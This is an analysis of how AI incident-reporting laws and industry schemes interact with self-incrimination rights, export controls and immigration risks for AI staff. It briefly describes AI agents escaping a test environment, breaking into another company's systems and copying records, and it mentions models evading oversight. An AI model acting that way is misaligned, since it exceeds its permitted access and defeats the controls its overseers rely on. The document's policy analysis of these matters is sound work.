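The Commerce Department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes the department's letter, which confirmed that a licence was "no longer required" for exports of the models, including deemed exports. During the 18 days the restrictions were in force, a foreign employee who opened Mythos 5 out of habit might have caused an unlicensed export. An honest incident report would have documented a possible violation by the employee and by whoever had left her account active.

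### Security clearances

Some AI staff hold security clearances for classified government work. Officials can withdraw a clearance without proving a crime. They ask whether the person's access is clearly consistent with national security and resolve doubts against the person. Their guidelines cover careless handling of protected information and misuse of computer systems, so an admission that someone skipped a required check would be relevant. Courts generally do not review the merits of these decisions.

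Officials count prompt, voluntary reporting in a person's favour, so an employee with a security clearance who has made one mistake may do better to report it than to let a colleague discover it. The American supervisor might lose a clearance, but this risk would not apply to the engineer on a work visa because, with rare exceptions, only American citizens can hold one.

### Immigration

Because the engineer's visa depends on her job, being fired could force her to leave the country even if no official decided she had done anything wrong. If she holds an H-1B, the main American work visa for specialists, she would ordinarily have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.

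The State Department can also revoke her visa at its discretion, without a conviction or proof of her state of mind. Revocation would make her deportable if she is in the country, and courts could review it only in narrow circumstances. Her report might contribute to that decision only by describing her as the person whose agent attacked an American company.

Immigration law also allows the government to deport a foreign national, including a permanent resident, for engaging in activity to violate or evade export-control law, even if no court has convicted her. The government must prove its case to an immigration judge by clear and convincing evidence, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. A consular officer can refuse a visa with only reasonable grounds to believe that the applicant is coming to break export-control law. The report about the skipped check would be of little use for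 either purpose, but a report about a transfer of weights could be important evidence.

An employee on a work visa could face questions about an incident each time she renews her visa or travels. A company petitioning for an H-1B worker must certify whether an export licence is required for her to see the technology she will work with, and an incident report that describes her work in detail could contradict that certification. The standard visa application also asks whether the applicant intends to violate export controls or engage in other illegal activity. At the border, officers can search a traveller's laptop and might find a draft of the report.

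Lying in response to such questions would be worse than admitting a mistake, since wilful misrepresentation can bar a person from the country permanently. Admissions can also be dangerous, because a traveller who formally admits to the elements of certain serious or dishonest crimes can be refused entry without a conviction. Carelessness with a network setting is not a crime of that kind, but the engineer may not know this, and she will probably have no lawyer with her when an officer asks. Much of the risk depends on whether immigration officers learn of the report, and so on how agencies share data.

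### Fear among foreign-born researchers

These risks affect a large share of the people who build AI. In 2020 temporary-visa holders earned 46% of American doctorates in science and engineering, and 37% of those graduates came from China, according to Xie and colleagues. Figures for AI researchers are usually based on where people studied rather than where they were born. The think tank MacroPolo estimated in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that about 37% of top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in the United States and about 38% in China, so by this rough measure most came from abroad.

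The most relevant survey is of university scientists. Xie and colleagues questioned 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 for *Caught in the crossfire*, a peer-reviewed paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (2023). Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 42% were afraid of conducting research, while 67% cited government investigations of researchers of Chinese origin as a reason for feeling unsafe. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them.

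Of the 445 scientists who intended to stop applying for grants, 84% said they feared legal liability if they made mistakes in forms and disclosures. This fear comes closest to the engineer's situation, because an incident report is also a disclosure to an institution that might treat an error as an offence. Filing one may be more frightening, because the engineer starts by admitting that something went wrong.

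The figures probably overstate the fear. Xie and colleagues surveyed people they could reach rather than a random sample, and they warn that frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. Respondents also faced other pressures, including anti-Asian hostility during the pandemic. They were academics of one background, with tenure or a path to it, which few employees of AI companies have.

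There is some evidence that scientists acted on their fears. *Reverse Brain Drain*, a brief from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by 75% after the China Initiative began. However, departures had already been increasing, and China was investing heavily to attract scientists. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, found that scientists who had worked with China published less in the life sciences afterwards. In interviews with 12 scientists, most said that the investigations had harmed their research, and they were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. Leaving information out of an incident report is a smaller step than leaving a country or dropping a project, so employees with similar fears may do it more readily.

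No survey appears to have asked AI employees whether worry about a visa would stop them from reporting an incident. Employees who are not at risk themselves could also stay silent because they worry about others. In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 37% feared that something they said or did might lead the American or Chinese government to target their family, friends or collaborators. An American engineer who discovers that someone has copied a model's weights may hesitate to report it because she will have to name the foreign colleagues who had access.

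## Does the right against self-incrimination cover people who must report?

The right against self-incrimination covers few of the people who must report. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution provides that no person "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself", a protection called the privilege against self-incrimination. It lets the engineer, whatever her nationality, refuse to answer the government's questions if honest answers could help to convict her. Her employer has no such right, and current AI laws require reports from employers. European law gives companies slightly more protection, and a German statute deals with the problem directly for data breaches.

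### The manager's interview

The engineer wrote her account the morning after the break-in, before any official had asked for one. Suppose her manager then tells her to answer his questions or lose her job. The Fifth Amendment restrains governments, so a private employer can normally make and carry out this threat. If she answers, prosecutors can later call the manager to testify about what she told him.

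A public employee would be better off. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), state investigators questioned police officers about fixing traffic tickets and warned them that they could lose their jobs if they refused to answer. The Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors could not use the answers. An engineer who tested the same agent at a state university could rely on this rule, but the university could still order her to answer and discipline her for what she revealed.

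The same rule can apply to a private employer if the government is behind the pressure. In *United States v. Stein*, prosecutors were investigating the accounting firm KPMG over tax shelters. Under Justice Department policy, a company's payment of legal fees for suspected employees could be held against it. KPMG feared an indictment, so it paid fees only for employees who cooperated with prosecutors. In 2006 a federal judge in New York blamed the government for this pressure and excluded statements that two of the defendants had made. In 2008 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of charges against thirteen defendants because the government had interfered with their right to a lawyer.

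*United States v. Connolly* came closer to the engineer's situation. Deutsche Bank's lawyers had interviewed a trader, Gavin Black, about manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. In 2019 a judge found that the government had in effect outsourced its investigation to the bank, and that Black had to talk or lose his job. She treated his answers as if the government had compelled them. But she refused to overturn his conviction on this ground, because she found that prosecutors had not used the answers against him. An appeals court overturned it in 2022 for an unrelated reason.

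Most internal reviews of AI incidents would fall short of this. In their letter, for example, the fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its internal reviews but did not tell it whom to question. An engineer would have a much stronger argument if officials had chosen which staff to interview, supplied the questions and made clear that they expected the company to dismiss anyone who refused. Even then, a California court would not have to follow the New York rulings.

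Companies often have their lawyers conduct such interviews so that lawyer-client privilege will cover the notes. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court extended a company's privilege to what its employees, including junior ones, tell its lawyers so that the company can get legal advice. The company can waive that privilege without asking the engineer, and its lawyers usually begin by telling her so, which is known as an Upjohn warning. She would need her own lawyer to have a confidential conversation that only she could disclose.

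The company may have no attorney-client privilege to give up if it holds the interview to prepare a report for outsiders. In *United States v. Ruehle* (2009), the finance chief of the chipmaker Broadcom had given the company's lawyers information to pass on to its auditors. The federal appeals court that covers California ruled that he had not spoken in confidence and let prosecutors use his statements. By the same reasoning, an interview that a developer conducts to fill in the state's incident form may be open to prosecutors from the start.

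### The company's report to the state

The manager's notes, the server logs and the engineer's written account are now in the company's files, and the company cannot refuse to produce them on the ground that they are incriminating. The Supreme Court settled this in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), reasoning that because the state creates corporations, it may inspect their books.

The company's staff cannot withhold its records to protect themselves either. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Braswell v. United States* (1988), a grand jury demanded the records of two small companies from their president, Randy Braswell. The other directors were his wife and mother, who had no authority over the business. Braswell argued that handing over the papers would amount to admitting that they existed, that he had them and that they were genuine. The Court ruled 5–4 that he held them as the companies' agent and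 had to produce them. The dissent argued that Braswell was himself a target and that the government could have given him a narrow immunity for the act of handing over the papers.

The majority added one safeguard, which bars prosecutors from telling a jury that the accused personally delivered the records. They may say only that the company did. That would help the engineer very little, because the danger to her comes from what the records contain.

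This rule applies regardless of a business's size or legal form. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) defended a ruling that applied it to limited liability companies, a common form for small firms. The justices in *Braswell* left open only whether it applies when a jury would inevitably conclude that a particular person produced the records, for example because that person is the business's sole employee and officer. A founder running an AI company by herself might therefore have an argument for an exception, unlike an engineer at a large developer.

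A report differs from an existing file because somebody has to write it. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Braswell* that an employee who must hand over records need not "condemn himself by his own oral testimony" unless he receives adequate immunity. If the state demanded that the engineer explain the missing check, she could refuse. The company would still have to answer, and the Court said in *United States v. Kordel* (1970) that it must find an agent who can do so without incriminating himself. The executive in that case had answered the government's written questions without claiming his privilege, and the Court upheld his conviction.

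The engineer should therefore hesitate before she drafts or signs the company's incident report, because she would be making the statements in it herself, without objection. She can ask someone else to write it, but that person can copy the admission from the account she wrote the morning after. The privilege does not protect the contents of that account, because it is a business record she created voluntarily.

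### When the law tells a person to report

Legislators could place the reporting duty on individuals, such as whoever is in charge of a test, instead of relying on the company. The Supreme Court has allowed many such duties, even when the report may incriminate its author.

In the earliest of the main cases, *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a fruit and vegetable wholesaler's conviction for breaking wartime price controls. He had turned over sales records that the controls required him to keep, and prosecutors had used them to convict him. But the Court said the government can compel oral testimony only in exchange for immunity.

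Twenty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the limits of the *Shapiro* rule in *Marchetti v. United States* (1968). Federal law required anyone who took bets for a living to register each year, name their agents and employees, and pay a $50 tax. Nearly every state prohibited gambling, and tax offices had to give prosecutors a list of those who had paid. The Court ruled that the government could not punish a gambler who claimed the privilege and refused to register.

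The justices gave three reasons why *Shapiro* did not apply. First, the law required new information from Marchetti, whereas the wholesaler only had to keep the kind of records he already kept. Second, the information had no public character. Third, the duty fell on a "selective group inherently suspect of criminal activities", whereas price controls applied to ordinary commerce. The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result in a companion case about monthly tax reports on gambling, which officials also passed to prosecutors. The government's aim of raising tax revenue rather than winning convictions made no difference.

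The government had also argued that nobody has a constitutional right to gamble, so a gambler who disliked the duty could give up gambling. The Court had accepted this argument in 1955 but rejected it in *Marchetti*, because the privilege exists for people who have already done something imprudent. Supporters of a strict AI reporting duty may similarly argue that an engineer who objects need not work on dangerous systems, and *Marchetti* would be the obvious reply.

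*California v. Byers* (1971) concerned a California law that required any driver who damaged property in an accident to stop and give a name and address. The state had charged a driver with overtaking unsafely and with failing to stop. Five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duty to stop was valid, but they did not agree on why.

Four justices in California v. Byers, led by Chief Justice Warren Burger, compared a driver's duty to give a name and address after an accident to the duty to file a tax return. They reasoned that it applied to millions of people engaged in a lawful activity, that its purpose was to settle civil liability, and that most accidents involve no crime. They also thought that a name and address were not testimony under the Constitution. The fifth, Justice John Marshall Harlan, conceded that Byers faced a real risk of incriminating himself, but voted to uphold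 the law after weighing the state's non-criminal purpose, its need for drivers to report themselves, and how much they had to disclose. Because the law required so little disclosure, the state still had to prove that Byers had driven illegally.

Harlan's reasoning matters most for incident reports, since the four other justices could not have upheld the law without him. He warned that a state could define the reportable event in neutral terms and then ask such detailed questions that it extracted a confession. Burger's opinion noted, without deciding, that a driver who had stopped might be able to decline to make any further statement. On that view, a person must file the report but may refuse to answer a particular question in it.

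### What the government must prove after compelling testimony

If the government compels the engineer to answer under an immunity order, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kastigar v. United States* (1972) requires prosecutors to build any later case against her from sources independent of her answers. The Court reasoned that this protects a witness as much as staying silent would.

Under the ruling, as excerpted in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, prosecutors would have to show where each part of the case against the engineer came from, not just rebut a suspicion of "taint", meaning contamination by the testimony.

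Compelled testimony can destroy a case built largely on legitimate evidence if it reaches the witnesses. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987, on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran. A jury convicted him in 1989, but an appeals court set the convictions aside because the broadcasts might have influenced witnesses at his trial. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), British regulators had compelled two former Rabobank traders to answer questions about LIBOR. The regulators later showed the answers to another trader, who became a key witness for American prosecutors. An appeals court threw out both convictions, holding that American prosecutors may not use testimony that a foreign government compelled. If a European regulator forced an AI engineer to explain an incident, American prosecutors would have to avoid using her answers, including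 through witnesses who had seen them.

Filing an incident report with a safety agency does not give an engineer immunity, even if she objects while completing the form, because the form is not an immunity order. An agency can issue such an order only with the attorney general's approval. In *Minnesota v. Murphy* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a person who answers official questions without claiming the privilege has normally not been compelled, even if he had a general duty to answer truthfully. An engineer who completes the form without claiming the privilege would therefore normally lose its protection.

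To claim the right, the engineer must also fear criminal prosecution in the United States. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), an oil operator reported a spill, as federal law required, and the Coast Guard used his report to impose a $500 penalty. Congress had barred the use of such reports in criminal cases, but the Supreme Court classed the penalty as civil, so neither that bar nor the Fifth Amendment protected him. Deportation is also a civil matter in American law. The engineer could not refuse to answer solely because she feared deportation, and an immigration judge could hold her silence against her. Under *United States v. Balsys* (1998), she also could not refuse because her home country might prosecute her.

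### The European position

European courts also distinguish between people and companies, but they draw the lines in different places. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on an individual's case in *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996). Inspectors investigating the drinks company Guinness had questioned its chief executive, Ernest Saunders, who faced up to two years in prison if he refused to answer. Prosecutors then read the transcripts to the jury at his fraud trial. The court found that this use of his answers made the trial unfair. It did not object to the questioning itself, so a regulator can require someone to explain what happened as long as prosecutors do not use the answers against them. The court also held that the right does not cover material that exists independently of a suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant, and this would include server logs.

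The same court has been more willing to allow limited duties to report. In *O'Halloran and Francis v. United Kingdom* (2007), it allowed Britain to require the owner of a speeding car to name the driver. It reasoned in part that people who choose to own and drive cars accept certain responsibilities. In *Marchetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about people who choose to gamble. A European government could make the argument about people who choose to build powerful AI systems.

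European Union law gives companies narrow protection against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a French chemicals company objected to questions in a cartel investigation. The EU's Court of Justice held that the European Commission could demand facts and documents, even ones that helped to prove a violation, but could not make the company admit the violation itself. An American company could not use the privilege against self-incrimination to refuse such an admission.

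Individuals have a broader right of silence than companies. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's financial regulator had fined a man €50,000 for putting off a hearing and then refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice declined to apply the weaker protection for companies and held that an authority may not punish a person for refusing to give answers that could establish his guilt of a crime, or of an administrative offence whose penalties are criminal in nature. Authorities may still penalise a person for failing to turn up or for delaying tactics. The engineer would therefore have more protection in Europe than in the United States, where she can claim the privilege only if she faces a criminal case.

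These rulings came from investigations in which an authority asked the questions. It is less clear how they apply to a duty to report before anyone suspects a violation. Under *Orkem*, a developer probably could not refuse to say that its agent had escaped or when. It might object to admitting that it had failed to take the precautions the EU's AI Act requires, but it would have to separate that admission from its explanation of the cause. In the engineer's case, the two are almost the same.

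### Germany's rule for data breaches

German lawmakers have settled a similar conflict by statute. They had a model in a 1981 decision of the Federal Constitutional Court about a bankrupt debtor. The court held that he had to answer questions about his affairs even if he revealed a crime, but that prosecutors could not use his answers without his consent. This is close to the American exchange of testimony for immunity, except that the debtor gets the protection automatically.

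In 2009 the German parliament applied the same idea to data breaches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation now requires an organisation to notify a regulator of most breaches of personal data, where feasible within 72 hours. Under sections 42 and 43 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, authorities may use that notification in criminal or administrative fine proceedings against the notifier or the notifier's close relatives only with the notifier's consent.

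The rule is generous to companies, which send most notifications and pay most of the fines. A developer can report that its own carelessness caused a breach without giving the regulator evidence it can use to impose a fine. The regulator can still fine the developer for notifying late, order it to fix its systems or act on a complaint from someone whose data leaked, and the people affected can still sue. German lawyers disagree about whether officials may use a notification as a lead to other evidence, though the statute's ban on "use" (*verwenden*) arguably covers leads too. Some also doubt that a national parliament may restrict fines under an EU regulation in this way, and the Court of Justice has not settled the question.

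The German rule protects the engineer much less. As worded, it protects the party with the duty to notify, which is her employer, so prosecutors could use the employer's notification against her. The employer also decides whether to give consent.

In the break-in, the company whose customer records the agent copied would have to notify the regulator, because the duty falls on the organisation responsible for the data. That company would receive the protection, but the AI developer, as a third party, could probably be fined based on that notification. To protect the people in this case, an AI law that borrowed the German rule would have to extend it to the developer's own incident report and explicitly cover employees.

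### The rules applied to an AI incident duty

The American cases are fairly clear about laws such as California's SB 53, which place the duty to report on the developer. The company cannot refuse to report on the ground that the facts are incriminating. If the facts incriminate an engineer, she can refuse to write the report, but she cannot stop the company from including what she has already told it. If the company named her, she could not use the Fifth Amendment to have her name or her admission removed, because the state would have compelled the company and not her.

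It is harder to predict whether a court would uphold a reporting duty on individual engineers. In the duty's favour, AI development is lawful, the state would want the information to prevent accidents, and it could not easily learn of a test that went wrong without a report. But an engineer would have to disclose far more than the name and address required of a motorist. A report useful to other developers would have to include the skipped check, and by Harlan's reasoning a court should consider that detail. The duty would also fall on a small group of specialists, though they are not suspected of crime as illegal bookmakers were.

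A reporting law would be most vulnerable to challenge if legislators combined the duty to report with a new crime, for example by making it an offence to release an AI system recklessly and requiring anyone who had done so to report it. An engineer could then comply only by confessing, as the gambler in *Marchetti* did by registering, and she could probably refuse under that ruling. A duty to report every escape from a test environment, whatever its cause, would be less vulnerable.

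A court could also save a doubtful law by adding a limited-use rule. California's highest court did this in *Byers*, though the U.S. Supreme Court later held that the Constitution did not require it. The state court had a good precedent because, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted, California already restricted the use of the reports it required from drivers after accidents that injured or killed someone. In *Marchetti*, by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to add such a rule because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the information. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports with other agencies, so a court might conclude that California's legislators made a similar choice, though sharing with an agency does not always mean sharing with prosecutors.

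No court appears to have ruled on any of these questions in a case about an AI incident. Courts also do not appear to have decided whether a developer's internal interviews count as the government's when outside evaluators or officials work inside the company. The answer might depend on whether those outsiders only watch tests or also help decide which employees the company questions.

A state could protect the engineer from federal use of her testimony, but it could not protect her employer's reports in the same way. If California ordered her to testify over her objection, federal prosecutors could not use her answers, because the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964) that one American government may not use testimony that another has compelled under immunity. Her employer has no privilege against self-incrimination, so that rule would not protect it. Even if California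 promised not to use a company's incident report against it, federal prosecutors could still subpoena the report and use it.

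## What do AI reporting laws and industry schemes promise to those who report?

Most AI reporting laws and industry schemes promise only to keep reports confidential. California, New York and the European Union all restrict public access to incident reports, but an official who holds a report may use it against the company that sent it or the people it describes. Only the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, would limit enforcement use, and its limits protect the developer but not employees. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill with more sponsors, contains no such limit. Industry schemes offer confidentiality by agreement, which does not bind prosecutors.

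| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (most capable models) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Frontier developers | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Commerce Department; in imminent danger, a law enforcement agency | Commerce Department |
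| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 72 hours; 24 hours in imminent danger | 7 days, or sooner in imminent or ongoing danger |
| Exempt from public-records law | Yes, if sent to the Office of Emergency Services | Apparently yes | Officials have a duty of confidentiality | No specific exemption | Yes, at federal, state and local level |
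| Who else may receive it | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Apparently much as in California | Other authorities that enforce the Act | State attorneys general who opt in | Other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement |
| Enforcement use limited | No | No | No | No | Yes, against the developer |
| Staff covered | Against retaliation only, for some safety staff | General state whistleblower law only | Against retaliation only | No | No |

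### California's SB 53

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a report needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. The engineer's employer could supply all of this without naming her or mentioning the skipped check. This short list of requirements may protect her better than any clause in the law, but it also lets a developer comply without sharing the lesson that would help other developers.

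Reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When the office or the attorney general shares them with other parts of government, officials must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The list does not include risks to the people a report describes. The same rule covers reports from employees who use the law's whistleblower channel, and officials need not remove an employee's name before sending her report to a federal agency. They must anonymise only the annual summaries, one of incidents and one of employees' reports, which start in January 2027.

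The attorney general enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 would not stop him from using a developer's report as evidence in a suit under other laws, such as the one against OpenAI.

When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the 24-hour report goes to an appropriate authority, which under the statute includes "any law enforcement agency" with jurisdiction. The first official to read the report could be a police detective or an FBI agent. Staff would have to write it while the facts were still unclear, perhaps before speaking to a lawyer.

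The emergency report may also be less confidential than an ordinary one. SB 53 exempts reports from the California Public Records Act if developers submit them to the Office of Emergency Services. That exemption would not cover a report sent only to a police department, so the police would need another exemption to withhold it, such as the one for investigative files.

SB 53 protects some employees from their employers. It covers staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The engineer might count as one of these employees, since she ran a test that could go badly wrong. But she reported a break-in that injured nobody and a breach of company rules. These probably don't amount to a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53, so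 her employer could dismiss her without breaking this part of the law.

### Why the Hugging Face breach probably fell below California's threshold

Two of SB 53's four definitions of a "critical safety incident" cover access to weights and loss of control, and both require a death or injury. Neither applied to the Hugging Face incident because nobody was hurt.

SB 53 also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. No public information suggests that Hugging Face's losses came near $1 billion.

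The remaining definition covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test of deception, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI said that the test prompted its models to pursue advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). California could argue that the breach qualified, because a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether agents deceive the people running it.

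But the state's complaint supports the opposite conclusion, because in its account the monitoring worked and people misread the alert. Agents that found a technical way out of their environment escaped a control, but they did not necessarily deceive anyone to do it. OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it owed California no report, and if the state had disagreed, a court would have had little to base a decision on.

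A developer can still volunteer a report on an event below the threshold, but the law may not keep that report secret, because its public-records exemption covers "a report of a critical safety incident". If the engineer's employer reported her agent's break-in to the state, a journalist could request the report and argue that the exemption did not apply because the break-in was not a critical safety incident. The state might find another ground for refusing, but the company could not know that in advance, and its lawyers would probably advise it to send nothing.

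### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely but gives developers 72 hours to report. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, a regulator that has fined banks and insurers for poor cybersecurity. California's developers report to a disaster-response agency with no such role. Other staff in the New York department bring enforcement cases, and no firewall separates them from the new office.

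New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. An engineer would have to rely on the state's general law, which protects workers who disclose what they reasonably believe is illegal or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Illinois passed its own frontier-model bill, SB 315, in 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counts the New York and Illinois laws among the frameworks that SB 53 inspired. It says such laws are meant to produce evidence about AI risks and let government bodies check what companies claim. That purpose helps explain why legislators did not restrict what officials may do with the reports. An agency that cannot act on a report can still learn from it, but it is less able to hold a company to its claims. The Carnegie report also urges California to make sure it receives enough information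 about serious incidents, which will be harder if companies treat each report as evidence against themselves.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act places a reporting duty on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. Under Article 55 they must report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. (Article 73 creates a separate duty for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring, whose providers will report to national authorities.)

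A code of practice sets reporting deadlines in days, which Article 55 does not. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission, and companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also give a root-cause analysis, including any failure of their safety measures. An honest root-cause analysis of the engineer's test would have to include the skipped check, which California's short and plain statement can omit.

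Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials to keep the information they obtain confidential. The interests this is meant to protect include trade secrets and the conduct of criminal and administrative proceedings, so the article protects investigators as well as the companies they investigate. It also leaves in place any duty to provide information under a member state's criminal law.

The Commission both receives these reports and punishes violations. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When it sets a fine, it must take into account the commitments a company has made under the code, so a signatory that reports promptly may pay less. The signatory could still be fined, because the AI Act has no equivalent of the German rule that keeps data-breach notifications out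 of fine proceedings.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, and companies that sign the code commit not to retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks. The directive also protects workers from liability for making a disclosure, but not from liability for their own conduct that they disclose.

### Voluntary channels

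Companies can share incidents with other developers through industry schemes even when no law requires them to report. The newest scheme is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed on 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Hugging Face among the contributors to the draft.

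The Linux Foundation compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Members would report incidents and near misses confidentially. SAFE would notify affected organisations, look for failures that recur across companies, and turn them into guidance for others, such as reusable tests and rules for detecting an attack. Reviews would cover human operations as well as models and software, so an omission like the engineer's would be in scope.

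Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE would require participating companies to disclose certain mishaps involving AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have to meet fixed deadlines, such as 72 hours for notifying customers.

These duties would help with safety but could increase a company's legal exposure. A victim's lawyers can demand records that SAFE has required a company to keep. Victims who are notified also learn whom to sue. In the engineer's case, the company whose records her agent copied would learn within days which developer was responsible. Working that out alone might have taken it weeks.

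SAFE's founders describe it as a place for learning, without blame or enforcement, that would respect "existing legal, contractual, and regulatory obligations". Members would still have to file any reports California requires, and regulators would keep all their powers. The Linux Foundation did not explain in its announcement how SAFE would respond to a subpoena or to a report that described a crime. A private body has few good options in either case, since only a legislature or a prosecutor can grant immunity. NASA's scheme rests partly on a commitment by the aviation regulator, and no regulator has made one to SAFE.

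Members of the Frontier Model Forum have a similar problem, since their 2025 agreement stops a rival from exploiting a disclosure but does not bind a grand jury.

Companies can also talk to the two main government testing bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which examine advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Neither can regulate or fine developers, so a developer may feel safer telling them about a failed test than telling an attorney general.

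Neither institute is insulated from enforcement, however. The British one belongs to a government department, and no statute specifically stops it from passing evidence of a crime to the police. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department, the main enforcer of export controls on technology. An incident report explaining how a foreign colleague got a copy of a model's weights would therefore be held by a department that can fine that colleague.

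### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is considering bills that would create a national reporting duty. Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill uses California's four definitions of a critical safety incident but removes the requirement of injury. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of a model would count. The bill does not define loss of control, but the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly qualify, and the engineer's break-in probably would too. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident once they had reason to believe it had occurred.

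The government would therefore receive reports of many more incidents, with less protection than in California. The reports would go to a new under secretary of commerce, who would also write the rules that developers must follow, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The under secretary would have to limit access to staff who need to know. But the bill exempts only independent verifiers' assessments of the largest developers from the federal Freedom of Information Act. Anyone could request an incident report, and the government could withhold it only under a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information.

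State attorneys general would be the readers most likely to act on a report, and they could opt in to receive every one, including those from members of the public. If the engineer used the confidential channel herself, her account could therefore go to a state attorney general, the office that demanded names from OpenAI in Alabama.

The July version would have barred states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers, but states would have kept their generally applicable laws, including the consumer-protection laws that Alabama and California have already used against OpenAI. An attorney general could therefore have received a report under the federal act and sued under state law.

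Trahan has since proposed keeping any state law that is more protective than the bill, but the new text had not come out by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that have not passed expire when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to press for laws on frontier-model safety, though it considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain because a Republican president would have to sign it (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

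A third proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would send incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which deliberately tries to make a system fail. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but that breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. For foreign employees, which agency receives the reports matters more than which incidents must be reported, because Homeland Security also decides work visa petitions and runs border checks.

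### The one bill that would limit use

Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists no other sponsor and no progress beyond the bill's referral to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

It would require developers to report a wide range of events within seven days, including a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems, thefts of weights, and the appearance of certain dangerous capabilities. They would also have to report near misses in which only luck or someone else's actions prevented serious harm. Behaviour would be exempt if it arose solely because a test was designed to elicit it and did not indicate what the model would do in ordinary use.

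In exchange, a limited-use rule would protect the developer. Nobody could use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. No federal, state or local government could use the information in the report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. The Commerce Department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the same limits would apply to them.

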